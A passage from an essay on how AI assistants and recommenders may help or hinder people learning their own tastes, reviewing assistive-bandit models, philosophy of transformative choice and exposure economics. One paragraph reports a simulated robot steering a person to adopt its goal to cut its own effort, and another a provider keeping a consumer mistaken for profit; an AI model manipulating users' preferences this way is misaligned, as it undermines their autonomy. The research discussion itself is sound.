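Each participant did this with eight such bets. The analysis covered the 586 people who had taken the better bet every time in the first stage. Those who had chosen the eight bets earlier picked them again 6.05 times on average, and those who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times. A separate group that had never seen the bets picked them 6.06 times. Alós-Ferrer and Granic fell somewhat short of the 650 people they had wanted in order to detect a small effect, but the gap of 0.03 choices between the first two groups gives little reason to think they missed one.

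Choosing something, then, doesn't automatically make people choose it again. This null result has limits, because the first choices involved no sacrifice and revealed nothing about the person making them. Bets also have exact odds and prizes, which leaves less room for people to construct a preference than they have with faces or politicians. Music and life plans are more like faces, so choices may well shape preferences there, but the evidence comes from brief experiments. Alós-Ferrer and Granic also cite work by Fudenberg and colleagues and by Maniadis and colleagues that casts doubt on anchoring effects like the one in the wine study, so preference reversals are better evidence for the construction account.

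### Acquiring a value

Chapman and Gneezy (2024) distinguish discovering a preference from acquiring a taste. Someone who comes to love string quartets only after a year of dutiful listening may have acquired the taste rather than discovered a preference she already had.

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences change people too deeply for them to judge the experience in advance. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, illustrates this with parenthood. A woman can't know what being a parent would be like for her until she is one, so she can't say how good that outcome would be. Parenthood may also change what she values. If she loves going out now, she may prefer a game night at home once she is a mother. Expected utility theory provides no rule for weighing her current preferences against the ones she would have later.

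Not every such change depends on one big decision. The philosopher Agnes Callard describes aspiration, in which a person works toward a value she doesn't yet fully grasp. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) draws on her account. Suppose the listener starts going to choral services because the singing is beautiful and her sister plainly finds something more in them. She can state part of her reason now, but she will understand the rest only if she comes to share the value. Callard calls such reasons proleptic. A mentor can encourage and teach her but cannot "implant a love of music" in her.

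John Stuart Mill made a broader case in *On Liberty* (1859) for leaving people free to try different "experiments of living". He thought that the worth of a way of life has to be shown in practice and that people develop their judgment by making choices. His argument works whether an experiment reveals that a way of life already suits a person or changes her so that it does. Mill also thought that people learn from one another's experiments, so homogenization could still affect self-knowledge indirectly. A listener surrounded by people who live as she does has fewer other lives to learn from.

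An assistant that never mentions sacred music or children could keep the listener from becoming someone who cares about them. She might lose no self-knowledge, because she could be right that she currently has no interest in either. Researchers would have to follow people for years to detect this effect, checking whether those with assistants take up fewer demanding pursuits, or abandon them sooner, than those without.

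One reply to Paul is that someone deciding whether to have a child could learn from parents' reports, which an assistant could collect and narrow to parents who used to be like her. Villiger answers that she can't turn these reports into a number she can use. Hearing that parenthood was worth 80 to someone else is like hearing that it is 80 degrees outside without knowing whether the scale is Fahrenheit or Celsius. To convert between two people's scales, she would need two outcomes whose values she knew on both, and none seem to exist. Ratings such as "liked" or "extremely liked" are easier to compare, but people may mean different things by them.

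This is a good argument against calculating the exact worth of parenthood. It is less convincing against testimony in general, because Villiger allows ordinary decisions to rest on approximate and partly mistaken beliefs. If most parents who resembled the listener said they would choose to have children again, she would have learned something, even without an exact value. She would still have to decide whether to judge by her present values or her future ones.

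The acquisition account also doesn't show that failing to acquire a value is bad for the user. She doesn't feel its absence now, and by becoming a parent she could lose other things she cares about. The complaint against the assistant is stronger once she has begun to aspire to a new value, for example if she has asked about choirs and the assistant keeps queuing piano trios.

### Advice for people who may change

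Villiger asks how far AI could help with such decisions if it worked as well as its data allowed. In easy choices, where a person could in principle rank all the options herself, AI can find options faster and predict outcomes better. But even in easy choices, a recommender can make its predictions come true by changing the person. A viewer who only moderately enjoys a type of film may grow to like it more if the service keeps suggesting such films, since people tend to like things more as they become familiar.

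Other choices are hard because neither option is better and yet they aren't equally good. Villiger gives the example of someone choosing between medicine and philosophy who cares about both helping people and pursuing truth. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, he thinks the person can settle the matter by committing herself, for instance by deciding to be someone who takes responsibility for others' well-being. This gives her a reason she didn't have before. A chatbot can help by asking questions or suggesting a reason that she then makes her own, but if she simply lets it decide, she hasn't committed to anything.

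A person who commits in this way constructs the preference herself, but behavioral data can't show that she did. Someone who commits to tennis over soccer will choose tennis next time, just as she would if she had always preferred it. A system fitted to her choices may therefore treat her preference as settled when she could still have decided either way. Villiger suggests programming AI systems to flag choices between different kinds of value where neither clearly outweighs the other.

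Villiger thinks AI cannot tell people facing a transformative choice how much they would value the outcome. An assistant might, for example, predict how much a woman would value parenthood from how many baby videos she watches. The prediction depends on a rule connecting the two. A rule drawn from other people's lives would not reflect her own values, and her past choices cannot show how she values parenthood because she has never experienced it. He is equally skeptical of chatting with a simulated future self, which has never raised a child either.

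But Villiger also says AI is good at finding overlooked options. The listener's assistant fails at that earlier step. It could mention parenthood even if it couldn't tell her what being a parent would be worth to her.

Lang is concerned about an adviser that helps someone live by her own values when those values may be changing. He imagines an AI that models both the user as she is and the person she wants to be, and gives advice meant to help her become more like that person. A user who has said she wants to be vegetarian asks whether to eat the meat a generous host cooked. The adviser reminds her of her goal, and she replies that it isn't her goal.

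She could be right that the model was wrong about her, she could have changed her mind, or she could still hold the value and be making excuses. An adviser that sticks to her original goal may hold her to a value she has outgrown, but one that accepts whatever she says today may help her talk herself out of a value she still has. Lang calls this the anchoring problem, which is unrelated to the anchoring in the wine study.

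His solution is for the adviser and the user to reason together. The adviser asks what she used to believe, what she felt when it gave the advice, and why this case differs from earlier ones in which she kept to a demanding goal. It asks for more explanation when a change is sudden, large and poorly motivated, but it doesn't overrule her. When the evidence is unclear, it leaves its models unchanged. Lang admits that guilt is an unreliable sign that someone is betraying her values. Huckleberry Finn felt guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery, although he was acting on a better value than the one he professed.

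A user may also trust the adviser too much. If it falsely tells her that she has never really wanted children, she may believe it and live accordingly, and the claim will become true. Lang proposes making the adviser cautious by default and letting users decide how strongly it may influence them. Whether users could make that decision well is an empirical question, which his philosophical paper does not test.

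A further difficulty is that both of the adviser's models come from what the listener has said and done, and she has never said anything about sacred music or children. Lang expects many advisers to send their users to other people and influences, but he concedes that this depends on what the user aspires to. His adviser could help her toward a value she had begun to aspire to, but it would have little reason to mention one she had never considered.

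## Helping someone who is still learning what they want

An assistant that infers what a person enjoys from her requests has a problem when she is still finding out what she enjoys. The jazz listener may not ask for string quartets because she doesn't yet know that she would enjoy them. Chan and colleagues modeled this situation mathematically as the assistive multi-armed bandit, in which the options are called "arms" after the levers of slot machines. Their model can be used to work out when an assistant helps or hinders a person's discoveries.

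### Who proposes, who decides and who finds out

The listener faces a fixed set of options, such as styles of music. Each has an average reward for her that never changes, and she doesn't know the averages at the start. Every round has three steps:

1. She proposes an option, going by what she has heard so far and how much she enjoyed it.
2. The assistant decides which option to take. It can accept her proposal or replace it, going by her proposals and its own past decisions.
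3. She experiences the option and feels the reward. The assistant never sees the reward.

The pair's regret after T rounds is

R(T) = Σ_t (μ* − μ_{a_t}) = Σ_k (μ* − μ_k) T_k

where μ* is the average reward of her best option, a_t is the option taken in round t, μ_k is the average reward of option k, and T_k is the number of rounds in which the assistant took it. Suppose piano trios are worth 6 points out of 10 to her and quartets are worth 8. If the assistant plays trios on 40 of 50 evenings and quartets on the other 10, the regret is 40 × 2 = 80 points. The formula counts only what she hears. It leaves out what she knows about her own tastes, so a pair can have low regret although she has learned little.

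The model describes preference discovery because the averages exist before she tries anything. It does not represent tastes that she constructs or acquires along the way.

### Settled preferences are easy to serve

Many systems that learn from behavior assume that people know what they like and occasionally slip. Helping such a person is easy. Suppose the listener knows that she prefers quartets and proposes them on 90% of evenings, but proposes trios on the other 10% out of inattention. Alone, she would lose 0.2 points an evening on average for as long as she kept listening. An assistant can do better by playing whatever she has proposed most often. A run of slips may mislead it in the first few evenings, but the chance that trios are still ahead in the count shrinks exponentially. Chan and colleagues use this to prove that the total expected regret is at most

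Σ_i (μ* − μ_i) / (√f* − √f_i)²

where f* is how often she proposes her best option, f_i is how often she proposes option i, and the sum runs over the worse options. In the example this comes to 2 / (√0.9 − √0.1)² = 5 points, however many evenings she listens.

A person who is still learning can't do as well. In an ordinary bandit problem, whatever strategy she uses, there are some rewards for which her regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, so her losses become rarer but never stop. An assistant can't eliminate these losses, because it has no more information about the rewards than she has.

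### Adding trials or repeating the favorite

An assistant can help a learner by making sure that she tries things. Chan and colleagues consider a person who usually proposes the option with the best average so far and sometimes proposes another. They prove (Proposition 2) that a suitable assistant can make the person and assistant together "consistent", meaning that their average regret per round falls toward zero.

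The assistant in the proof follows a schedule. On certain rounds it ignores her proposal and takes an option that is due for a trial, and on all other rounds it takes whatever she has proposed most often. The trials must go on forever but become rarer. For example, they could fall on evenings 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, rotating through the styles. That makes 10 trials in the first 100 evenings and 100 in the first 10,000, so their share drops from 10% to 1%. Because she keeps hearing every style, her averages approach the true ones, and she comes to propose the best style most often. Averaged over all evenings, she loses less and less enjoyment to the trials.

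This assistant also improves her self-knowledge, since she ends up with an accurate average for every style, including those she dislikes. But this is guaranteed only in the long run, not after any particular number of evenings, and she has to put up with music she didn't ask for.

Without the timetable, the assistant only repeats the listener's most frequent proposal. This worked for the person with settled preferences, but it can fail for a greedy learner, who always proposes the option with the best average so far (Proposition 4). The proof uses two options, one with a known value and one without. Suppose the listener knows that trios are worth 6 to her. Quartets are worth 8 to her on average, but she rates the first one she hears 4, so she proposes trios. Once the assistant plays trios too, she hears nothing that could change her mind, and each new proposal puts trios further ahead in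 the assistant's count. The pair then loses an average of 2 points every evening. Since this happens with positive probability, the average regret doesn't fall to zero.

The greedy listener would have got stuck without the assistant, though, because after one bad quartet she would have listened only to trios for the rest of her life. The result shows that this assistant can fail to get her unstuck, not that it kept her from something she would have found without it.

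### When an assistant overrules experiments

That charge applies only if the person would explore on her own. Suppose the listener knows that trios are worth 6, expects quartets to be worth 5, and asks for a quartet at random on 5% of evenings. Over 50 evenings, she asks for one 2.5 times on average. Without the assistant, she gets what she asks for, so the chance that she hears at least one quartet is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If the assistant always replaces those requests with her usual trio, she hears none.

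What this costs her depends on what quartets are worth to her:

- If they are worth 8 and one is enough to convince her, she will switch to quartets after the first. Alone, she then has an expected regret of about 35 points over the 50 evenings, most of it from the time before she finds out. With the assistant, her regret is 100.
- If they are worth 4, her 2.5 experiments cost her 5 points on average when she is alone. The assistant saves her those points, but she still doesn't know that quartets are not for her.

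So overruling her can raise her enjoyment while reducing what she learns. A purely greedy listener with the same expectations would never ask for a quartet, so the assistant would make no difference to her.

The damage comes from how the assistant interprets a rare request. Suppose someone who nearly always wants trios asks for a quartet. An assistant that assumes settled preferences will see a slip it should correct, while one that allows for learning will recognize that the request may be an experiment. The example fits AI agents better than recommenders, because a streaming service rarely refuses to play what a user searches for.

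### Why choices must carry information

The assistant never sees a reward, so it can learn what she enjoys only from her proposals. Oddly, this means that a person who chooses badly on her own may be easy to help.

Chan and colleagues show this with a rule called win-stay, lose-shift, in a setting where each experience is either good or bad. A person following it repeats the last option if it was good and otherwise picks another at random. Suppose the listener enjoys quartets on 80% of evenings and trios on 50%. Alone, she will keep spending two sevenths of her evenings on trios, because she abandons quartets after every bad one. But an assistant that knows her rule can tell from her proposals whether she enjoyed each evening. If it played a quartet yesterday, she will propose another today if she enjoyed it and something else if she didn't. The assistant can therefore use the best possible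 bandit strategy on her behalf (Proposition 5).

The pair then does as well as an ideal learner, even though the listener's rule uses only her last experience. She may be unable to say which style she likes best or how the others compare. The assistant has discovered her tastes but she hasn't, which is the risk described in the fourth premise. If a study measured only her enjoyment, this outcome would look like a complete success.

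A further result (Proposition 6) puts a number on how much her choices must convey. Suppose her best option could be any of N options with equal probability, and the assistant is to pick a wrong one with probability at most f. Her proposals must then carry at least

(1 − f) log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which option is best, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. With 16 styles and an error rate of 10%, that is 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6 bits. The proof rests on Fano's inequality, a theorem that limits how often anyone can guess correctly from uninformative clues.

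It follows that her proposals must carry at least as much information about what she has experienced. If she has never heard a quartet, the assistant can't learn from her requests whether she would enjoy one. Chan and colleagues therefore point out that an assistant that only takes its best guess every round cannot reach the lowest possible rate of regret. To reach that rate, the assistant has to give her the experiences that make her later requests informative.

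### Fifty rounds with simulated people

Chan and colleagues then trained neural networks to act as the assistant in games of 50 rounds with four options. Each option paid one point or nothing, with a fixed probability drawn at random from between 0 and 1. Someone who knew the best option from the start would average 40 points. They simulated people with five learning strategies:

- Epsilon-greedy takes the option with the best average so far in 90% of rounds and a random one in the rest.
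- Win-stay, lose-shift is the rule described above.
- Thompson sampling chooses each option as often as it currently seems likely to be the best.
- Upper credible limit gives uncertain options a bonus and adds some randomness, as a model of how people play such games.
- The Gittins index is the ideal strategy for an endless game in which later rewards count for less.

The table gives the change in total points compared with the same simulated person playing alone. The middle column shows results for an assistant trained with that person's strategy, and the last column shows results for one trained with someone who already knew the best option but sometimes made mistakes.

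| Person's strategy | Assistant models the learning correctly | Assistant assumes settled preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the assistant had a correct model of the player, it helped everyone except the Gittins player, who already played almost perfectly and did slightly worse with help. Chan and colleagues attribute that loss to imperfect training. When the assistant assumed that preferences were settled, four of the five players did worse than they had alone. The epsilon-greedy player, who resembles the listener who experiments now and then, lost the most.

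An assistant can also do harm by modeling the wrong kind of learner. An assistant trained for Thompson sampling left the epsilon-greedy player 2.18 points worse off. But one trained for the epsilon-greedy player helped all the other players except the Gittins player, so an assistant may not need an exact model of each person.

In a variant of the game, the assistant moves first in each round and either takes an option itself or lets the person choose. It sees her choices only when it lets her choose. The trained assistant typically began by taking the options evenly so that she could learn what each was worth. It then let her choose and observed her choices, and in the remaining rounds it exploited what it had learned. An assistant trained with a person who already knew her preferences skipped the exploring stage, since she had nothing to learn from it.

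The assistant explored only because this raised its and the person's total reward. It stopped when further trials would no longer increase that reward, even if the person it was helping was still curious about the other options. An assistant meant to protect her self-knowledge would need that as a separate goal.

These results come from simulated people who used strategies the assistant had been trained on. The rewards were also fixed, regardless of circumstances. Real listeners get tired of a style, as they did in the music experiment, and a record that suits a dinner party may distract someone who is working. Chan and colleagues name both the artificial strategies and the unchanging environment as major limitations.

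### How much a learner's choices reveal

Much of the later work is about what an observer can infer from watching someone learn. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021) points out that ranking options is fairly easy, because a good learner chooses better options more often. Estimating how much she likes each one is harder. The error in that estimate can't shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of times she tried the option, and a good learner soon stops trying options that seem worse.

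In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer that only predicts and doesn't intervene, though they treat Chan and colleagues' paper as the closest earlier work. If a viewer's average regret falls toward zero, the observer can do almost as well as she does by naming whatever she chose last. But no method can guarantee a good estimate of how much she likes the other films. If she has settled on thrillers, her choices would look the same whether she finds romances slightly dull or unbearable. The observer can recover her full tastes if she keeps choosing other films at a rate that reflects how much she likes them, but then she has to keep watching films she enjoys less.

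Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, argue that an observer should aim to recover the learner's current beliefs, because they drive her choices. Their method uses how likely she is to pick each option to infer how much better she thinks one is than another. In simulations, it needs rounds when she is still exploring, because once she has nearly settled, very different beliefs produce nearly the same behavior. For the jazz listener, even a perfect version would reveal only that she expects little of quartets. As in the fruit game, that expectation may well be too low, and an assistant that faithfully acted on it would preserve the mistake.

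Another handicap is that a recommender usually observes only whether a user accepts or rejects what it offers. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) models a user who learns from the items she accepts and rejects one only when another is clearly better. The recommender can still find her best option, but it needs many more rounds to do so reliably. In the basic case, reducing its chance of error from 10% to 1% takes about ten times as many recommendations, compared with about twice as many if it could observe her enjoyment directly. Rejections are more informative than acceptances, because a user who accepts an item may only be curious.

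The task is harder when the user learns slowly. Yao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, assume that a user judges an item accurately only after trying similar ones. They describe a feedback loop in which a slight bias in past recommendations gives her lopsided experience, which biases her choices and therefore what she is recommended next. She may misjudge the best item, reject it, and so miss the experience that would correct her judgment.

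For a user who is still learning what she wants, one recommender's regret grows roughly as T^(½ + γ), where T is the number of rounds and γ is larger the more slowly her estimates improve or the more erratically she explores. Ignoring constants, regret after 10,000 rounds is about 100 if γ is close to zero, 1,000 if γ is 0.25, and 10,000 if γ is 0.5. At γ = 0.5, the recommender does no better per round as time goes on. The recommender therefore also performs better when the user learns.

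### People who learn imperfectly

All these models rely on an assumption about how people learn, and a wrong one can do harm. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) extends the model to a simulated person who is too wary of risk. The assistant sees what type of reward she got but not how much it was worth to her, and it tries to correct for her bias.

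When the riskier option was better, she averaged 82.0 points alone and 84.1 with help, a difference just short of statistical significance. An unbiased player earned 100.4. When the safer option was better, help lowered her total from 161.4 to 159.2, because her caution had been an advantage. Evidently, an assistant can know someone's bias and still not be useful to her.

In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) estimated from data how people learn, instead of assuming a rule. They recorded 12 people learning to steer a robot arm with hand gestures, fitted a model of their learning, and used it to teach 10 others. The arm drifted to one side, and the robot exaggerated the drift at first so that people would notice it. Participants steered significantly better when the robot taught them than when it left them to learn alone.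 This is rare evidence from real people, but they were learning how a machine moves. The robot knew the correct answer in advance, whereas no assistant knows in advance how much someone will enjoy quartets.

In one of the same paper's simulations, a person wanted to put an object in a particular tray, but the robot knew that only another tray had room. Its task was to get the object into the tray with room while intervening as little as possible. Nobody had told it to change her mind, but it pushed hard early on because it had less to do once she adopted its goal. An assistant that can influence tastes might likewise reduce its regret by getting the listener to like what it already plays, and the record would look just like successful discovery.

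How much an assistant teaches also depends on how far ahead its makers tell it to look. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who diagnoses patients using tests that an algorithm selects. She interprets one test correctly, slightly overrates a second, and badly overrates a third, which is the most informative. If the algorithm leaves out the third test, her expected squared error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later one. If it orders all three, her error is 0.2525 for the first patient and then zero, because in this example she learns what a test means by using it once.

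If the doctor sees only two patients, leaving out the third test gives a lower total error, 0.18 against 0.25. From the third patient on, using all three tests is better. Noti and colleagues prove that the more weight an algorithm gives to future patients, the more informative the tests it selects. As in Feynman's restaurant problem, learning is worth more when more choices lie ahead, although the doctor learns about disease and the listener learns about herself.

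### The assumption that people know what they want

The broader theory of assistance still mostly assumes that the person knows her own preferences. It studies "assistance games", in which a person and a machine pursue her goal together but only she can see it. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extends these games to roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, but its simulated person acts on the true goal from the start. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the same assumption.

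*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to modelling a person whose preferences change. Her preference can differ from round to round, and the paper's methods bring the pair's total reward close to at least 63% of what the best fixed way of cooperating would have earned. However, she still knows her preference in every round, and the sequence of preferences has to be set before the game begins. The paper also proves that there are fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn if preferences may depend, in the worst case, on earlier rounds, as tastes do when people acquire them from what an assistant has played.

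Some research on shopping agents no longer assumes that users already know what they want. *AcCoRD* (2026) tests agents on preferences that form only once the agent mentions a relevant feature, and *Beyond expert users* (2026) proposes agents that help people form preferences in conversation.

The results in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) give reason to doubt that a chatbot would explore for its user without special design. The researchers had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model play 100-round bandit games, 200 times per condition. When two options gave rewards equally often, people in earlier research split their choices about evenly. The models, at their least random setting, chose one option at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of games, and they switched after only 3% to 9% of losses.

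Making the models' choices more random didn't reliably help. In a game where one option was clearly better, Gemini's average winnings fell from 74 to 50 at the most random setting. All three models tested have since been replaced by newer ones, and they were playing for themselves rather than assisting anyone. Still, random variation is a poor substitute for the schedule in Chan and colleagues' proof, which ensures that every option gets its trials.

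In nearly all of these models, the assistant is meant to benefit the person and fails only through ignorance or impatience. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) instead considers a provider that chooses what a consumer experiences while she learns her tastes. This provider may have aims of its own.

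## How control over exposure speeds or slows learning

Economists Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin present this model of a provider in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*. The consumer often experiences several things at once and feels only her total enjoyment, so she has to work out which of them she liked.

Suppose the jazz listener's assistant starts playing duets for clarinet and accordion. The clarinet adds 8 points to her enjoyment of an evening and the accordion adds 2, but she believes each adds 5. She expects 10 points from a duet and gets 10, so she has no reason to change her mind. She could listen to duets for years without finding out that she loves the clarinet and barely cares for the accordion. An evening of solo clarinet would give her 8 points instead of the 5 she expected, and she would start to correct her estimates.

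### Learning from mixtures

In the model, her enjoyment on occasion t is

u_t = α + x_t′β + ε_t

α is how good the evening would be without music, x_t lists how much of each good the evening contains, and β lists what a unit of each is worth to her. x_t′β multiplies each amount by its worth and adds up the results, which gives 8 + 2 = 10 for a duet. ε_t is random variation from things like a headache or good company. She knows α but not β, which never changes.

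She estimates her tastes from everything she has experienced so far:

β̂_t = (X_t′X_t)⁻¹ X_t′(u_t − α1)

X_t is a table of her past experiences with one row per occasion, u_t lists how much she enjoyed each, and 1 is a column of ones, so she subtracts α from every entry in u_t. This is ordinary least squares, which picks the values that minimize the sum of squared gaps between the predicted enjoyment and what she felt. Nobody does this calculation in her head, so the assumption is generous. It gives her a perfect memory and sound reasoning, which means that if she still fails to learn, the cause is what she was given to experience.

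The matrix Z_t = X_t′X_t summarizes past joint consumption. When each good is either present or absent, the diagonal of Z_t counts how often she has had each good, and the other entries count how often she has had each pair together. Suppose she heard a clarinet and an accordion alone once each, on unusual evenings that left her with an estimate of 5 for both, and then heard ten duets. Each instrument's diagonal entry is 11 and the entry for the pair is 10, so nearly everything she knows about the clarinet comes from evenings when the accordion was playing too.

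After each new experience, she changes her estimates in proportion to the surprise, meaning the gap between what she felt and what she expected:

β̂_t = β̂_{t−1} + [W x_t / (1 + x_t′W x_t)] × surprise

W is the inverse of Z before the new experience. With the history above, a solo clarinet evening moves her estimate for the clarinet from 5 to about 6.0 on average. It also moves her estimate for the accordion from 5 to about 4.1, although she didn't hear one. She is confident that the two together are worth 10, so if the clarinet is worth more than she thought, the accordion must be worth less. Without the ten duets, the same evening would have raised her clarinet estimate to 6.5 and left her accordion estimate at 5.

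The duets taught her the total and also made her more confident about each instrument. The variance of each estimate, which measures how unsure she should be, fell by nearly half over the ten duets, but the estimates stayed as wrong as before. A researcher who asked her only how sure she was of her tastes would have concluded that she was learning them.

Della Lena and colleagues point out that this kind of learning can look like constructing preferences. A person may value the accordion differently after an evening without one, even though her taste for it is fixed. So someone whose valuations shift may still have had something to discover.

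The duets leave her estimates unchanged on average only because her two errors cancel, and random variation still changes them. If she overrated the accordion by 3 points and underrated the clarinet by 1, the provider would need three clarinets for every accordion. To find the right mixture, the provider has to know both her true tastes and what she believes about them. Della Lena and colleagues suggest that a firm could learn this about its customers as a group through surveys and market experiments. An assistant would find it much harder to learn this about one person.

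A provider with this knowledge could even make her beliefs worse. Suppose she has heard each instrument alone once and one duet, and the provider plays her a band with three clarinets and two accordions. Enjoyment in the model adds up across instruments, and she expects 25 points but gets 28. She can't tell which instrument produced the extra enjoyment, so she raises her estimate for the clarinet to about 5.7 and for the accordion, which she already overrated, to about 5.2.

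### Which experiences teach the most

If she has no lopsided history to correct and the amounts of each good can't be negative, she learns fastest by trying one good at a time, each equally often. After t experiences, her expected squared error, added up over n goods, is σ²n²/t, where σ² is the variance of the random variation. With four instruments and 100 evenings, that is 0.16σ². Any plan that mixes instruments does worse.

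A person learns all her tastes in the long run only if her experiences keep letting her distinguish the effect of each good from the effects of the others. Della Lena and colleagues illustrate their model with film data in which Daniel Radcliffe and Rupert Grint appear in exactly the same films, so no one can tell from the box-office takings which actor audiences pay to see.

A provider that knows neither a consumer's tastes nor her beliefs can still speed up or slow down her learning if it knows which goods she has experienced together. In one of the paper's examples, a consumer has tried four goods, here called clarinet, accordion, fiddle and harp, once each on their own. She has also tried clarinet with accordion, accordion with fiddle, and fiddle with harp. The table shows how much one more experience would reduce her expected squared error, calculated from the paper's formulas with the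 overall size of the experience held constant.

| Next experience | Reduction in expected squared error |
|---|---|
| All four, with more accordion and fiddle | 2% |
| Accordion alone | 10% |
| Clarinet alone | 13% |
| More accordion and harp than usual, less clarinet and fiddle | 23% |

The mixture in the top row is popularity-biased exposure. It follows the dominant pattern in her past listening (the eigenvector of Z with the largest eigenvalue), so it mostly repeats what she already knows and teaches her as little as any mixture of the same size can. The mixture in the bottom row is correlation-breaking exposure, which varies the instruments in the direction where she has the least information. It is the best next step, but another mixture may be better after that, so the provider has to recalculate each time.

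"Less than usual" makes sense for product features, such as a sweater's softness. A music recommender can't give a listener negative exposure to an instrument such as the clarinet, but it can favor items that the listener has rarely heard alongside others.

"Popular" here means common in the consumer's own past. Della Lena and colleagues compare popularity-biased exposure to Netflix's Top 10 lists and Amazon's Best Sellers, which show what is popular with everyone. The comparison works if the model's consumer represents a whole audience, as they allow. But our jazz listener is one person who has hardly heard any chart music, so a playlist of current hits could teach her more than another piano trio would. Evidence that recommenders favor hits therefore doesn't show that they slow any particular person's learning.

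The advantage of single goods also depends on enjoyment adding up. If the listener likes a clarinet and an accordion together more than the sum of the two, she has to hear them separately and together to learn that. She must also judge correctly how good an evening would be without music. If she underestimates that by one point, she will credit the extra point to whatever she hears, and even endless solo evenings would leave her believing that the clarinet is worth 9 and the accordion 3.

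### What a provider gains from slow learning

In the paper's main application, the provider is a monopolist that charges the consumer exactly what she thinks a product is worth. Suppose an accordion recording costs 1 to supply and a clarinet recording costs 5. The listener will pay 5 for either, so the provider earns 4 on the accordion and nothing on the clarinet. If she knew her tastes, she would pay 8 for the clarinet, and the provider would earn 3 on it.

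The provider is therefore better off by 1 if she stays mistaken. She loses 3 by paying 5 for something worth 2 to her, so together they are worse off by 2. If future sales matter enough, the provider may first sell her a mixture that protects her high opinion of the accordion, even at some immediate cost.

If the clarinet recording cost only 2, the provider would earn 6 on it once she knew her tastes, so the provider would want her to discover the clarinet. Della Lena and colleagues give the example of Microsoft Office. Many people bought it for Word and then came across Excel and PowerPoint, which they had undervalued.

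In this model, learning her own tastes protects the listener from overpaying for the accordion, but the money value of her new favorite, the clarinet, goes to the provider. While she undervalues the clarinet, she can buy a recording worth 8 to her for 5. Once she learns what it is worth to her, the monopolist charges her 8. A streaming service with a flat monthly fee couldn't raise the price of one instrument in this way, so the result fits shops better than subscriptions.

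Under the model's assumptions, a provider that doesn't know a user's tastes does best with popularity-biased exposure if it expects her to be disappointed on average, and with correlation-breaking exposure if it expects her to be pleasantly surprised. Players in the fruit game undervalued most of what they hadn't tried, which gives some reason to expect pleasant surprises.

All of this assumes that the listener hears only what the provider plays her. She never asks for a clarinet solo or hears one at a friend's house, and no competitor offers her one. Della Lena and colleagues leave competition and consumers' own experiments to future work. Their model therefore assumes the third premise, that people don't make up for lost trials elsewhere, and offers no evidence for it.

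### When exposure changes the taste

So far the clarinet has been worth 8 points to the listener no matter how often she has heard it. Samsun Knight, who teaches marketing at the University of Toronto, drops that assumption in an article in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* (2026). Knight explains in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* that earlier economists had modeled taste as something people build through exposure, with more exposure always increasing enjoyment. In his model, enjoyment rises with familiarity up to a point and then falls.

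Suppose the listener's enjoyment of choral music starts at 3 points, rises to 8 once she has heard it twenty times, and falls to 4 if the assistant then plays it every night. Piano trios currently give her 6. An assistant that tries two choral pieces will detect little enthusiasm and return to the trios. It has estimated her current enjoyment correctly, but because it acts on that estimate, she never hears enough choral music to love it.

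Knight imagines a recommender that tested early hip-hop on disco and funk fans in 1978, measured low engagement, and stopped promoting it before people had time to learn to like it. This thought experiment assumes that listeners would have had few other ways to hear the music.

In the model, a platform can make two mistakes. It may understand how familiarity works but judge its recommendations over weeks or months, while tastes develop over years. Or it may treat engagement, such as clicks and listening time, as a sign of fixed quality and overlook how its own recommendations have changed what people like. A platform that makes the second mistake eventually stops exploring altogether (Dolan, 2026, *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*).

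Dolan also describes a trap called straddling. Suppose the listener values piano trios at 7 after a break from them and at 4 when she is tired of them, and never values cocktail piano above 4. The assistant plays trios until their value drops to 4, tries cocktail piano, gets another 4, and then alternates between the two. It never stops playing trios for long enough to learn that she would enjoy them again. Its predictions all come true because it keeps creating the conditions that make them true, which Knight calls a self-confirming equilibrium.

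Less accurate predictions can help in this situation. In Knight's 1,000 simulation trials, moderate prediction error raised long-run satisfaction, while too much lowered it. Because of the errors, the system played overplayed items less often and gave simulated users a chance to start liking unfamiliar ones. The benefit was clearer with three or more items, because a perfectly accurate system never played a new item often enough for users to develop a taste for it.

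But random mistakes may be a poor way to get this benefit from a large catalogue. If 5% of tracks are random and spread evenly over 100 styles, the listener hears a given style by accident once in 2,000 tracks on average, so she would need about 40,000 tracks to hear choral music twenty times. Salvador (2026) notes in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* that a platform could introduce variety deliberately instead of relying on errors.

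### Two different losses

In both models, the listener loses something by hearing more of the same. In the model by Della Lena and colleagues, she doesn't discover that she already loves the clarinet. In Knight's model, she misses a taste she could have acquired, which harms her self-knowledge only if she wrongly concludes that she could never come to like choral music. She could make a similar mistake about the piano trios if she mistook tiredness for a lasting dislike.

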